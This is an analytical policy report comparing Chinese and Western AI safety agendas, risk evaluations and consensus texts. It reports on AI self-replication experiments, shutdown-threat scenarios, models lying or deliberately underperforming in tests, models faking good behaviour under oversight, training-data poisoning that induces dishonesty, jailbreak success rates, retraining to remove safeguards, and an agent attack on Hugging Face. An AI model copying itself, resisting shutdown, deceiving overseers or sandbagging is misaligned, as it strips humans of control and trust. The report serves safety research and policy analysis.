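Funding is even harder to compare, because no one appears to have published figures for what Chinese and Western funders spend on each problem. A comparison with Western funding would also be partly circular. One of the 13 sources for the 2025 draft is the British government's list of priorities for one of its own grant programmes, so the agenda was bound to resemble what at least one Western funder already supported.

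There is some direct evidence of a different ranking. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but thought it unlikely in the near term, so gave it a medium-to-low priority for governance. The think tank also tested AI models that write code and found that most had inadequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Casper and Mindermann, by contrast, list systems that resist oversight among the three developments that most urgently need research.

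The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because research takes years and a government can reasonably put off regulating an unlikely danger while scientists study it. Western experts are also divided. The 2025 Singapore text quotes the Report's finding that some experts consider a loss of control within several years implausible and others consider it likely. The think tank's view would fit within that range, but its reasoning may differ. It ranks harms by how likely they are in the near term, while people who put loss of control near the top usually do so because of how bad it would be.

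Chinese standards bodies show a similar mixture. One published a 90-page report, on a subject close to the companion report's, that lists 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards. Separate guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents mention frontier risks only briefly. Both sides can support research on incident response even if one is thinking of a failing chatbot and the other of a model that helps make a pathogen.

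### Open-weight models

The shared agenda is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot let anyone download leading models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are three to 12 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could therefore appear in a downloadable one within a year.

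Developers of closed models can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a model. None of this works once the weights are public, so the protection has to be built into the model and survive attempts to remove it.

The most promising method is to filter the training data. If developers remove texts about dangerous biology before training, there is less dangerous knowledge to recover from the model later. In one 2025 study that Casper and Mindermann cite, a model trained on filtered data was more than ten times as resistant to learning such material as models given safeguards after training. Researchers do not yet know which other abilities filtering works for, or how to filter very large multilingual datasets accurately.

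Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model. The best current techniques resist only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small adjustment to the model. Safeguards discussed in the 2025 edition often failed after a few dozen steps. That may be progress, but the figures come from different studies, and a determined user can run many more than a few hundred steps.

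Casper and Mindermann therefore want developers to test models before release by deliberately retraining them for harm, as an attacker would. Few developers do this today. Casper and Mindermann also want ways to trace a harmful model back to its origin, and preparations for misuse that isn't prevented.

The Singapore Consensus does not recommend that any developer keep its weights private. It calls for research on practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, but it proposes none for open release and does not say what should happen when a model fails the retraining test. The agenda excludes policy research, which partly explains these omissions, but a technical test usually includes a definition of failure.

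The Singapore Consensus presents the choice between open and closed models as a trade-off. It says that some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, that others might concentrate power or hold back science if kept closed, and that a third group might be dangerous either way. It gives no examples of any group. It also warns that some developers are about to release open-weight models with abilities close to those that closed developers rate as high-risk for biology. It does not name these developers, although it names Anthropic and OpenAI when discussing particular models and incidents. The omission may be diplomacy towards Chinese participants. It may also reflect the evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish much more about their tests.

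The proposals would cost some companies more than others. Filtering out biology may weaken a model that its developer hopes to sell to drug companies, and a retraining test needs specialists whom smaller laboratories may lack. A closed developer can often avoid both expenses by relying on its filters. Even free research can be expensive to apply, so the general argument that rivals can share safety research cheaply is weaker here.

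Chinese developers could still gain the most from a method for making open weights safe. Without one, governments will have a stronger argument for restricting open weights, and companies whose business depends on open release would suffer first. American developers have less at stake commercially, but they too are exposed to misuse of other companies' models. Both sides therefore have a reason to support the research, even if they disagree about releases in the meantime.

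Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan also discussed open weights at a forum in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. All three sit on the Singapore steering committee. But of the three Chinese developers named above, only Alibaba had someone in the discussions that produced the 2026 text.

### How a difference in ranking would show

Asking contributors to make trade-offs would reveal their priorities. At the next meeting, the organisers could ask each person to privately divide a fixed research budget among the listed problems, then publish the averages for Chinese and other institutions. If the Chinese group put most of its money into agent security and misuse while the others favoured tests for loss of control, their priorities would differ in a way the shared list does not show. The organisers would need to compare company staff and academics separately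 between countries, because the Chinese group now includes both and the two professions may disagree more than the countries do.

Researchers could run a similar test on publications without anyone's cooperation. They would take papers from the same major conferences, assign each safety paper to a heading in the Singapore agenda, and compare each heading's share of the safety papers from Chinese and Western institutions. If, for example, 10% of the Chinese safety papers and 30% of the Western ones concerned loss of control, that would suggest that the two groups rank the problems differently, even if the Chinese institutions had written more papers in total. Those classifying the papers should not see the authors' affiliations, and papers with authors from both groups should form a separate category.

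A gap in publications could still have other causes. Some oversight experiments require the most capable models or a lot of computing power, and Chinese academics may have less access to both. Grant calls would help separate preference from ability, since a funder can ask for work that its researchers cannot yet do.

For open-weight models, the best evidence will be whether Chinese developers publish the results of hostile retraining tests and delay or change a model because of them. The fair comparison is with Western developers that also release weights, since companies that never do so don't face the same decision.

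## How Chinese risk evaluations compare with the Report's evidence

Many Chinese developers publish little about the safety of their models, but Chinese research institutes test both those models and American ones. On most risks, their results point the same way as Western tests of similar models, as we would expect if scientists in China and the West agree on the essentials. The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI systems can copy themselves. On that question, one Chinese team's findings are closer to the British government's than to those of another Chinese team.

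### The main Chinese evaluations

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI issued a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory applied it to 18 models and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025). For the newest edition, version 1.5 (15 February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models and updated five of the seven risk areas. The two they left out were biology and chemistry, which count as one area, and collusion between AI agents. Zhou Bowen, who sits on the Singapore steering committee, is a co-author.

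The framework behind these tests reached version 2.0 in July 2026. That November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for open-weight models. Concordia AI wrote the adaptation with Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI in English. Kwan Yee Ng and Stephen Casper, who both helped write the Report, commented on the adaptation.

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents the first results, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control, but not manipulation. Concordia AI published another quarterly report in May 2026 and launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July.

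The government institute CAICT started a series of tests called the AI Safety Benchmark in 2024. The early rounds mainly covered harmful content, data leaks and ethics, so they provide little evidence on the four risks compared here. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance released its own test, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. Zeng Yi, China's nominee to the Report's Expert Advisory Panel, co-authored the paper.

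### How a model gets its zone

In the Shanghai method, the laboratory starts from outcomes that nobody should tolerate, which it calls red lines. It then looks for concrete threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. These scenarios are the yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls.

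The testers build a scenario by asking where the model would operate, who or what would cause the harm, and what the model would have to be able to do. In one hacking test, an AI agent gets a computer with security tools and internet access and has to find a hidden piece of text on another machine. The scenario assumes an attacker who knows something about hacking and uses the agent to work faster. A high score therefore suggests that the model would help such an attacker, but it does not show that the model could run an attack alone, which the laboratory tests separately.

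The laboratory also ranks the models by general ability. It rescales each model's score on a test so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1:

rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

It then averages the rescaled scores, giving equal weight to general tests and tests in the relevant risk area. This is a sensible way to compare models within one edition, but the result depends on which other models were tested. On GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI assistants, DeepSeek's R1 scored 50.3, the weakest model 4.9 and the strongest 61.2, so R1's rescaled score was about 0.81. If the strongest model had scored 90, R1's rescaled score would have been about 0.53, even though its own GAIA result was the same. Rescaled scores therefore cannot show whether a model has reached a fixed threshold, and readers should not compare them between editions.

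Chinese and Western evaluators share many of their tools. The laboratory ran its general tests of AI agents on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and one of its main hacking tests, CyBench, comes from American researchers. Concordia AI's platform also uses CyBench, along with a set of hacking tests from Meta. When Chinese and Western evaluators reach the same result, they may have used the same tests, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent tests would be. Sharing tests also makes disagreements easier to investigate.

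### What the Shanghai tests found

The laboratory tested 18 models in July 2025. Eight were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek, and the other ten came from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. None of the 18 crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research, in which a system secretly pursues a goal other than the one its developers set.

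Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, because they changed the opinions of the people or models they talked to. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and for deception, but several reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were in the yellow zone. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It also found that safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion gradually worsened in newer models.

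However, "most models" is a weak summary of danger because the 18 models differed so much. On GAIA, the smallest Llama model scored under 5 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored over 61. Where the strongest models fall matters far more than the count, because a dozen harmless small models do not offset the danger from a large one.

The February 2026 edition covers 13 models. Eight are Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu AI, and the other five are from Google (two), Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Liu and colleagues expanded the test of autonomous attacks to 32 simulated environments. They found newer reasoning models much more persuasive than earlier ones. They also trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced shifts in opinion by up to 62%. In another experiment, mixing 1–5% flawed material into a model's training data was enough to make the model dishonest on unrelated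 subjects.

They had less success with agents that store memories and make their own tools as they work. Such agents can pick up unsafe shortcuts, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. The authors also watched agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but did not find that mixing with other agents made them less safe.

### The four risks side by side

The table compares the 2026 edition of the Report with results from the July 2025 Shanghai edition, the only Shanghai edition with a zone for each of the four risks.

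| Risk | Source | Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Shanghai AI Lab | No model crossed the yellow line | Hacking exercises on 18 models | High, for the models tested |
| Cyberattack | Bengio and colleagues | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in attacks | Mainly AI companies' security analyses | High that it happens |
| Biology and chemistry | Shanghai AI Lab | Most models may be in the yellow zone | Tests of knowledge, refusals and laboratory troubleshooting | Low; needs detailed threat modelling |
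| Biology and chemistry | Bengio and colleagues | Some new models might help novices make weapons | Developers' tests before release | Low; developers could not rule it out |
| Manipulation | Shanghai AI Lab | Most models are in the yellow zone | Changes of opinion in conversations | Fairly high |
| Manipulation | Bengio and colleagues | AI text can be as effective as human writing | Published experiments | Fairly high, in experimental settings |
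| Loss of control | Shanghai AI Lab | Mostly green, with several reasoning models yellow | Staged tests of deception and self-replication | Moderate |
| Loss of control | Bengio and colleagues | Systems lacked the necessary capabilities | Review of research | Fairly high, but tests may miss abilities |

Chinese evaluations match the Report's evidence most closely on biology and chemistry. The Report relies on decisions by three developers, which the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* names as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three said they could not rule out that their models would give real help to a novice who wants a weapon, and each added safeguards as a precaution. Shanghai AI Laboratory reported similar uncertainty, but about whether models had reached the earlier warning stage on its own scale.

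Other tests gave similar results. On Concordia AI's platform, four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures, and two did better at planning cloning experiments. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute likewise found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting in the laboratory. These tests cover only knowledge and advice, and don't measure the materials, equipment and practical skill that a person would also need to make a pathogen.

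The findings on cyberattack are compatible, though they appear to conflict. A model can save an attacker time by writing a convincing email or a piece of code, even if it would fail the harder exercises that the Shanghai yellow line requires. Bengio and colleagues also looked at what attackers had done, while the laboratory tested models in a controlled setting.

The evaluations differ on how far models' hacking skills had advanced by the end of 2025. Liu and colleagues report that models quickly solved easy and medium tasks, but consistently failed those that needed long planning and seldom recovered from their own mistakes. AISI found that in 2025 models began to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience, up from beginner tasks in 2023. Both may be accurate, because AISI reported the best result by any model, whereas Liu and colleagues' summary describes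 models in general. AISI's measure is more useful to a government that wants to know what capabilities attackers will soon have.

Concordia AI's figures also show fast growth. In a year, the best score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7, and the best CyBench score rose from 25 to 40, both out of 100.

The two sides agree that AI can persuade people in experiments. The new persuasion tests in the February 2026 edition measured how well models change the opinions of other models. These tests help judge whether one AI agent could mislead another, but they are weak evidence about whether AI can persuade voters or customers. In experiments with people, participants also know they are being studied, and they may change their opinions more easily than they would in everyday life.

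Loss of control is the hardest risk to compare because it is a situation that nobody can test for directly. Shanghai AI Laboratory's web page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", almost word for word the definition in the Report's January 2025 edition. The laboratory tests abilities and tendencies that could contribute to that situation, such as lying under pressure or deliberately doing badly in a test.

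Evidence from both sides also shows that narrow training can have broad effects. The Shanghai experiment with contaminated data resembles one in the Report's November 2025 update, in which models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on other topics. Concordia AI tests models' honesty as an early warning of loss of control. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50.

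### Can an AI system copy itself?

In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University announced that two AI systems had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. One ran on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The researchers set up each model as an agent and told it to copy itself. They counted a trial as a success if a working copy ran separately from the original. Both systems succeeded in at least half of the trials. The researchers contrasted this result with those of OpenAI and Google, which had reported the lowest level of risk for stronger models. In a later study, the Fudan group found the same ability in about a third of 32 systems.

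The announcement echoed the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had proposed in Beijing nine months earlier. But the red line on self-copying concerned copying without human approval, and the Fudan researchers had told the models to copy themselves. Their experiment showed that the models could do this, but not whether they would do it against their developers' wishes.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen seven months later and reached a much milder conclusion. It put only reasoning models in the yellow zone for self-replication. Neither of Fudan's two is a reasoning model, so both must have been green. The laboratory used a stricter definition of self-replication, which requires an agent to set up a complete working copy on other machines or clusters without human supervision, so a model could easily pass the Fudan test and fail this one.

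In April 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute divided self-replication into stages. To spread without permission, a system has to obtain its own parameters, get money and computing power, install itself elsewhere, and keep running when people try to remove it. The best models could do many of the separate tasks but had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. It later reported much higher success than in 2023, although still in simplified settings.

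The Report's January 2025 edition lists autonomous replication as one of several abilities, including deception and hacking, that could help a system undermine human control. By that standard, Fudan's result is evidence of one such ability and cannot by itself show a loss of control. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still judged that systems lacked the capabilities for one.

The Fudan researchers were right that the copying step was easier than the companies' ratings suggested and that a model of modest size could do it. They went too far in calling this a crossed red line, if a red line is an outcome that nobody should tolerate. Their models could already access their own parameters, which is normal for an open-weight model on its owner's computer but not for a closed model in a guarded data centre. The British test may be too reassuring about open-weight models, because these models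 do not need to steal their parameters.

Liu and colleagues made the tests harder in the February 2026 edition by adding a scenario in which an agent has limited resources and faces repeated threats of shutdown. This scenario comes closer to the question the Fudan study left open, because it examines what an agent does to survive as well as whether it can follow an instruction.

### Why the results differ

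Sometimes the evaluators tested different models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 selection included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not the stronger Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released both on the same day, but only Opus 4 had extra protection against biological misuse. The laboratory's caution about biology is therefore based on a weaker set of models than the Report's.

Two evaluators can also test different versions of a model under the same name. The laboratory could reach closed models only through the service that their developers sell to customers, with safeguards in place, whereas a developer can test a version that has not been trained to refuse. If the customer version refuses a question about toxins, an outside tester may record low ability even though the model could answer without its safeguards. This matters less for open-weight models, which outsiders can alter.

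The Fudan and Shanghai teams tested the same two models but set different thresholds, which explains most of the gap on self-replication. Thresholds may also depend on how a developer plans to release a model. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set warning levels more conservatively, because they lose control of a model once they release it. Under that rule, two models with the same hacking score could need different treatment. The Report sets no thresholds, so a model cannot pass or fail by its standards.

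Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. They say they will add it if evidence appears. The Fudan study, which came from China, is at least some evidence if public parameters make it easier for an escaped system to copy itself.

In other cases, evaluators read the same result differently. Concordia AI's risk index combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in 2025. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than experts at planning cloning experiments, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, scoring 71.5 to the experts' 79. Those scores would worry a company deciding whether to add safeguards, but the models' risk indices are low because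 they account for the safeguards already in place.

Both readings are reasonable, but each can mislead. A low index can understate the risk if someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards. When Concordia AI tested 31 methods of getting around safeguards, only 40% of models scored above 80 for resisting them. The November 2025 update to the Report similarly found that skilled attackers succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts. A measure of capability alone can overstate the risk from a carefully guarded model, because it gives that model the same score as an equally capable unguarded one.

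The index also shows that risk varies widely between Chinese companies. In the year to late 2025, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell for hacking, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biology. An American model, xAI's Grok, had the sharp increase in loss-of-control risk. Comparing Chinese and Western models as two groups would hide most of these differences.

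### Chinese studies in the Report's references

If Chinese tests agree with the Report, it matters whether the Report's writers used them. The Report does not sort its references by country, and there appears to be no published count of the Chinese ones. A useful count would exclude papers in which a Chinese company only describes its new model.

The 2026 edition could have used the Fudan study and the first Shanghai results, but version 1.5 and the Beijing institute's test came out after its cut-off date. Language is probably a smaller obstacle to using these studies than it would be for policy documents, because Chinese laboratories publish most of their technical work in English. CAICT's results, which appear mainly in Chinese, would be easier to miss.

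Chinese authors use the Report. Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 edition for methods of identifying risks and for the point that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added danger. These citations and the shared definition of loss of control suggest that the Report has influenced how some Chinese evaluators frame their work. However, Concordia AI's staff help to write both the Report and the framework that cites it, so a citation from CAICT or from a company with no part in either would be better evidence of that influence.

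### What the models of 2026 have overtaken

The Report and Shanghai AI Laboratory both give results for older models. The laboratory finished its latest tests on 31 January 2026, two months after the Report's evidence ended. Its biology and chemistry results, which version 1.5 did not update, cover only models available by 10 July 2025.

The findings on hacking are now the most outdated. In July 2025, no model crossed the Shanghai yellow line. A year later, Casper and Mindermann reported that new models had sharply increased the discovery of software flaws, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In November 2026, Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Fangcun AI, told the Global Times that some models had already shown they could attack autonomously. This was his opinion, not a test result, and his company sells safety services. But the Hugging Face attack supports his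 claim and is hard to reconcile with a green-zone rating or a limit on models' long-term planning.

Concordia AI's updates show the same trend. It reported in August 2026 that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May, it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had not changed. The May finding is plausible because blocking a known type of dangerous request is much easier than making an agent trustworthy in unfamiliar situations.

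The judgement that systems lack the capabilities for loss of control now needs new evidence too. The Hugging Face attack shows that systems can get into other people's computers outside simulations, though it does not show that a system could have copied itself and survived elsewhere. The older results on manipulation have probably held up best, since both sides had already concluded that models can persuade people.

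### A joint test

A Chinese and a British team could investigate why their results differ by each running both teams' self-replication tests on the same models. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are the obvious candidates because both already use Inspect. They would choose fixed versions of a few models and agree on how much time, computing power and outside help each agent gets. If a model passed the Fudan or Shanghai test but failed the British one whichever team ran them, the design of the tests would explain the gap. If the same test gave different results when the other team ran it, the teams would have to look for a difference in how they set up the agent.

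The teams should compare their thresholds in a separate step. Before testing, both should write down which results would put a model in each zone. Afterwards, they should exchange the records with the models' names removed, and each should classify the other's results. If the scores match but the zones do not, the teams disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which further experiments will not settle.

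The teams could begin with open-weight models, which they can test without any company's permission. Liu and colleagues have already tested one from Google and six from Chinese developers. Self-replication is also a more pressing question for these models than for closed ones. Governments would learn less about the strongest American systems, which are closed. To test those, a Chinese institute would need a developer to give it access to a model without safeguards, and an American company or its government seems unlikely to agree to that soon.

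For biology evaluations, each side could keep its test questions private and publish only how models compare with its own human experts, at least until research under the Singapore agenda produces a reliable system for secure evaluation.

Manipulation would be a cheaper and safer risk to test first. The teams could have the same models argue the same everyday topics with volunteers in China and Britain, then measure the volunteers' opinions again some weeks later. If the models changed minds equally in both countries, both could use the same yellow line. Otherwise, each country would need its own, even for identical models.

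## Whether the shared texts agree by being vague

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Report define loss of control in almost the same words, yet Chinese and British evaluators used different criteria when they tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. The joint documents may hide similar differences, since people who disagree can sign the same sentence if it is vague enough. Chinese and Western names on a text may show only that its drafters found wording both sides could accept. A more representative group of signatories would not remove the problem, because thousands of people can agree on a phrase and mean different things by it.

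### How people agree without agreeing

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described two kinds of incomplete agreement. In the first, people agree on a particular measure for different reasons. Two people may both want to protect an endangered species, one because she believes humans have duties to nature and the other because he hopes the species will yield a medicine. In the second, people agree on a principle but not on what it requires, as when supporters of racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein mostly defended the first kind, because it lets judges decide a case without settling their philosophical differences.

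By that standard, signatories who call for screening synthetic DNA orders have a solid agreement, even if one fears terrorists and another fears careless laboratories. Their agreement is weak when they call for "trustworthy" AI, because a censor and a civil-liberties lawyer could both support that and then want opposite things.

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied cooperation without consensus at a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Trappers, amateur collectors, administrators and professional biologists all dealt with the same specimens and maps, though they wanted different things from them. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, meaning objects flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. Cooperation also depended on precise records.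 The museum's director gave collectors exact instructions on what to record about each animal, so biologists could use a specimen whatever the trapper's reasons for catching it.

Neither account requires anyone to be vague on purpose. *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication*, by the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg (1984), argues that leaders often deliberately choose words with several possible meanings because this holds a group together and lets the speaker deny an unwelcome interpretation later.

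Diplomats also use ambiguous wording to reach agreement. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses chengren (承认), which usually means "recognise". The wording helped the two governments to exchange ambassadors, but they still disagree about what the United States accepted.

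Vague wording helps when the parties can act separately. Two funders can both pay for research on the security of AI agents without agreeing on their reasons. But vague wording only postpones a dispute when somebody must later apply it to a case, such as a regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a red line. A research agenda can therefore be vaguer than an assessment, whose readers want to know what is true.

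### Four tests

Four questions help to show how much a text commits its signatories to.

- Does the sentence exclude anything? A reader can write down its opposite and ask whether any serious expert would defend it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that realising AI's benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance", which fails the test because nobody argues for bad governance.
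- Does it carry a number or a threshold? The English and Chinese versions of the 2026 London statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety disagree about how much money and how many lives are at stake. Readers can notice this only because both versions contain figures.
- Does the text record dissent? A useful record shows which claim is in dispute and what the other side thinks.
- Does the text rank its items or only list them? Everyone can add a favourite problem to a list, whereas a ranking makes some signatories accept that theirs matters less.

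These tests measure how precise the wording is, which doesn't show whether the signatories were sincere. A scientist can sign a precise sentence without reading it closely, and a vague sentence may be an honest description of poor evidence.

### Loss of control in the 2026 Report

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control twice. In the executive summary, they define it as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In the chapter on the subject, their definition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and nobody knows how to stop it for three days, until the cloud company finds the accounts and closes them. This arguably fits the summary's definition, since there was no clear path to regaining control during those three days, but it does not fit the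 chapter's, because closing the accounts cost little.

Both versions exclude some cases. The word "anyone's" leaves out a system that a criminal controls, however much damage it does. A footnote also leaves out passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop governing themselves. The Singapore text includes passive loss, under the same name and with nearly the same definition. An expert worried about dependence on AI and one worried about AI agents escaping control could therefore both rank "loss of control" highly in Singapore, but the Report's chapter covers only the second expert's concern.

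The summary's next sentence begins, "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". This commits the Report to the claim that the systems of 2025 could not yet cause a loss of control, which new evidence could disprove. Seven months earlier, Bengio and Yao had signed a statement in Shanghai that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control. The two texts are compatible, since a system can resist its developers in an experiment and still be far from permanently escaping their control, but the Report's sentence is more cautious.

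The sentence gives no threshold, however. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not agree on which capabilities a system would need, or at what level. The judgement that systems fall short can still be sound if they fall far short. The agents of the time lost track of longer tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting computing power. As such gaps close, the judgement becomes harder to check without an agreed threshold.

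The chapter's summary states that some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think they are "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". These positions can overlap, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could call it implausible and still think it deserves attention. The January 2025 edition was more specific, describing some experts who thought loss of control was likely within several years. The 2026 summary omits both that group and the time frame.

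The chapter records dissent much better. It cites six sources for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. It explains that doubters think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It also traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

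The chapter's loosest wording is its definition of misalignment. A system is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". A Chinese chatbot that refuses to discuss a banned political subject does what its developer and regulator intended but frustrates its user, so it is aligned or misaligned depending on whose intentions count. A Chinese official and an American civil-liberties lawyer could therefore both accept the definition without conceding anything.

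The Report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects, and compares them only by the strength of the evidence, without ranking loss of control against other risks. Evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity is robust, while evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from models, laboratory studies and theory. This comparison shows how much scientists know about each risk, but not which one a government should deal with first.

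### Red lines in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a note that restates its research agenda for policymakers. One of the priorities under loss of control is "defining clear, operationalizable red lines", and the note refers readers to the section on assessing that risk, but that section names no red line.

Most of the words in the priority exclude little. "Defining" leaves the task for later, and "clear" adds little because nobody would ask for an unclear line. "Operationalizable" is more restrictive. It means that somebody must be able to test whether a system has crossed the line, which rules out formulas such as "AI must never harm humanity". "Red lines" commits the signatories to some limits, which an opponent of all limits would reject. But the Fudan researchers, who thought that copying on instruction crossed a red line, and the British evaluators, who used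 a stricter test, could both support this priority without changing their views.

The Singapore text is less specific than the five Beijing red lines, which Chinese and Western scientists proposed in 2024 and several of its senior contributors had signed. A likely reason is that the Singapore text needed the support of many more people, including staff of companies that would have to obey the lines. The agenda also excludes policy research, and its contributors may have thought that governments should choose the limits.

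Elsewhere Casper and Mindermann make more testable claims. They report a broad expectation among scientists that hacking abilities at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model will spread, in some cases through open models, "causing cybersecurity disruptions within months". This gives a specific model for comparison and a rough deadline, so a reader in mid-2027 can judge whether the expectation was right, although "disruptions" leaves some room for argument. The next paragraph contains a much safer prediction: "A major, AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years." No event could contradict this, because an attack may have been possible even if none has happened by 2030.

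The note also claims to give the research directions that experts judge most urgent. It lists 35 under seven headings, without ranking them within or between headings, and then adds several that apply everywhere. A funder with money for five projects would learn little about which to choose. The executive summary singles out three developments as especially important, but they cover misuse, open-weight models and systems that resist oversight, which is nearly everything a contributor might care about.

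### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 mentions loss of control in several places. Its most direct statement, in a short paragraph on AI agents, is that as people give AI systems more freedom to act, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". It adds that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk because it does not reliably catch models that fake good behaviour or recognise when they are being tested.

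The first claim rules out the view that greater freedom makes no difference, but "significantly" is undefined. Experts could accept the sentence whether they expect the risk to rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from one in ten to one in three. The claim about oversight is stronger, since a developer who believed its present safeguards were adequate would have to reject it. The paragraph gives no numbers, cites no research and omits the doubters cited in the Report, even though Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel. Elsewhere the panel cites research on AI models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down, and argues that developers' use of AI to write code makes a loss of control more likely. The panel also gives seven examples of areas in which it says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, and loss of control is not among them.

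The panel deals with dissent mainly in a disclaimer that the content represents "a broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably "unanimous") agreement. The disclaimer applies to every sentence, so a reader cannot tell whether all 40 members accept the paragraph on loss of control or ten of them object to it. A reader also cannot cite the paragraph as the opinion of Song Haitao or Wang Jian, the two Chinese members. The Report's procedures at least allowed a member of its advisory panel to attach an objection to a particular passage.

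Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, an article mainly about the panel's independence and funding. They write that the panel is mandated to document disagreement as well as consensus but presents "a smoothed broad consensus" instead. They are not hostile to the project, as Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel. They want the panel to publish the level of support that counts as consensus, explain how it handles minority positions and set out competing views with the evidence for each.

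The critics slightly misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The real wording is about what others may expect of members, and it allows for some who endorse everything. This does not weaken the criticism, because a disclaimer consistent with both complete agreement and widespread dissent is even less informative than the one they describe.

Tucker and colleagues also ask how the panel ranked its topics, since catastrophic risk gets more prominence than they think it deserves and matches the research interests of some well-known members. Their complaint about emphasis is debatable, because the panel gives substantial space to human rights, child safety and neglected languages. But the panel explains its selection only by calling the topics "some of the most pressing ones".

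The criticism of vagueness is wrong about economics, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows who disagrees, by how much and why. The estimates it compares range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold. It cites a survey that attributes most of the experts' disagreement to how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less to whether AI will advance. It also contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect.

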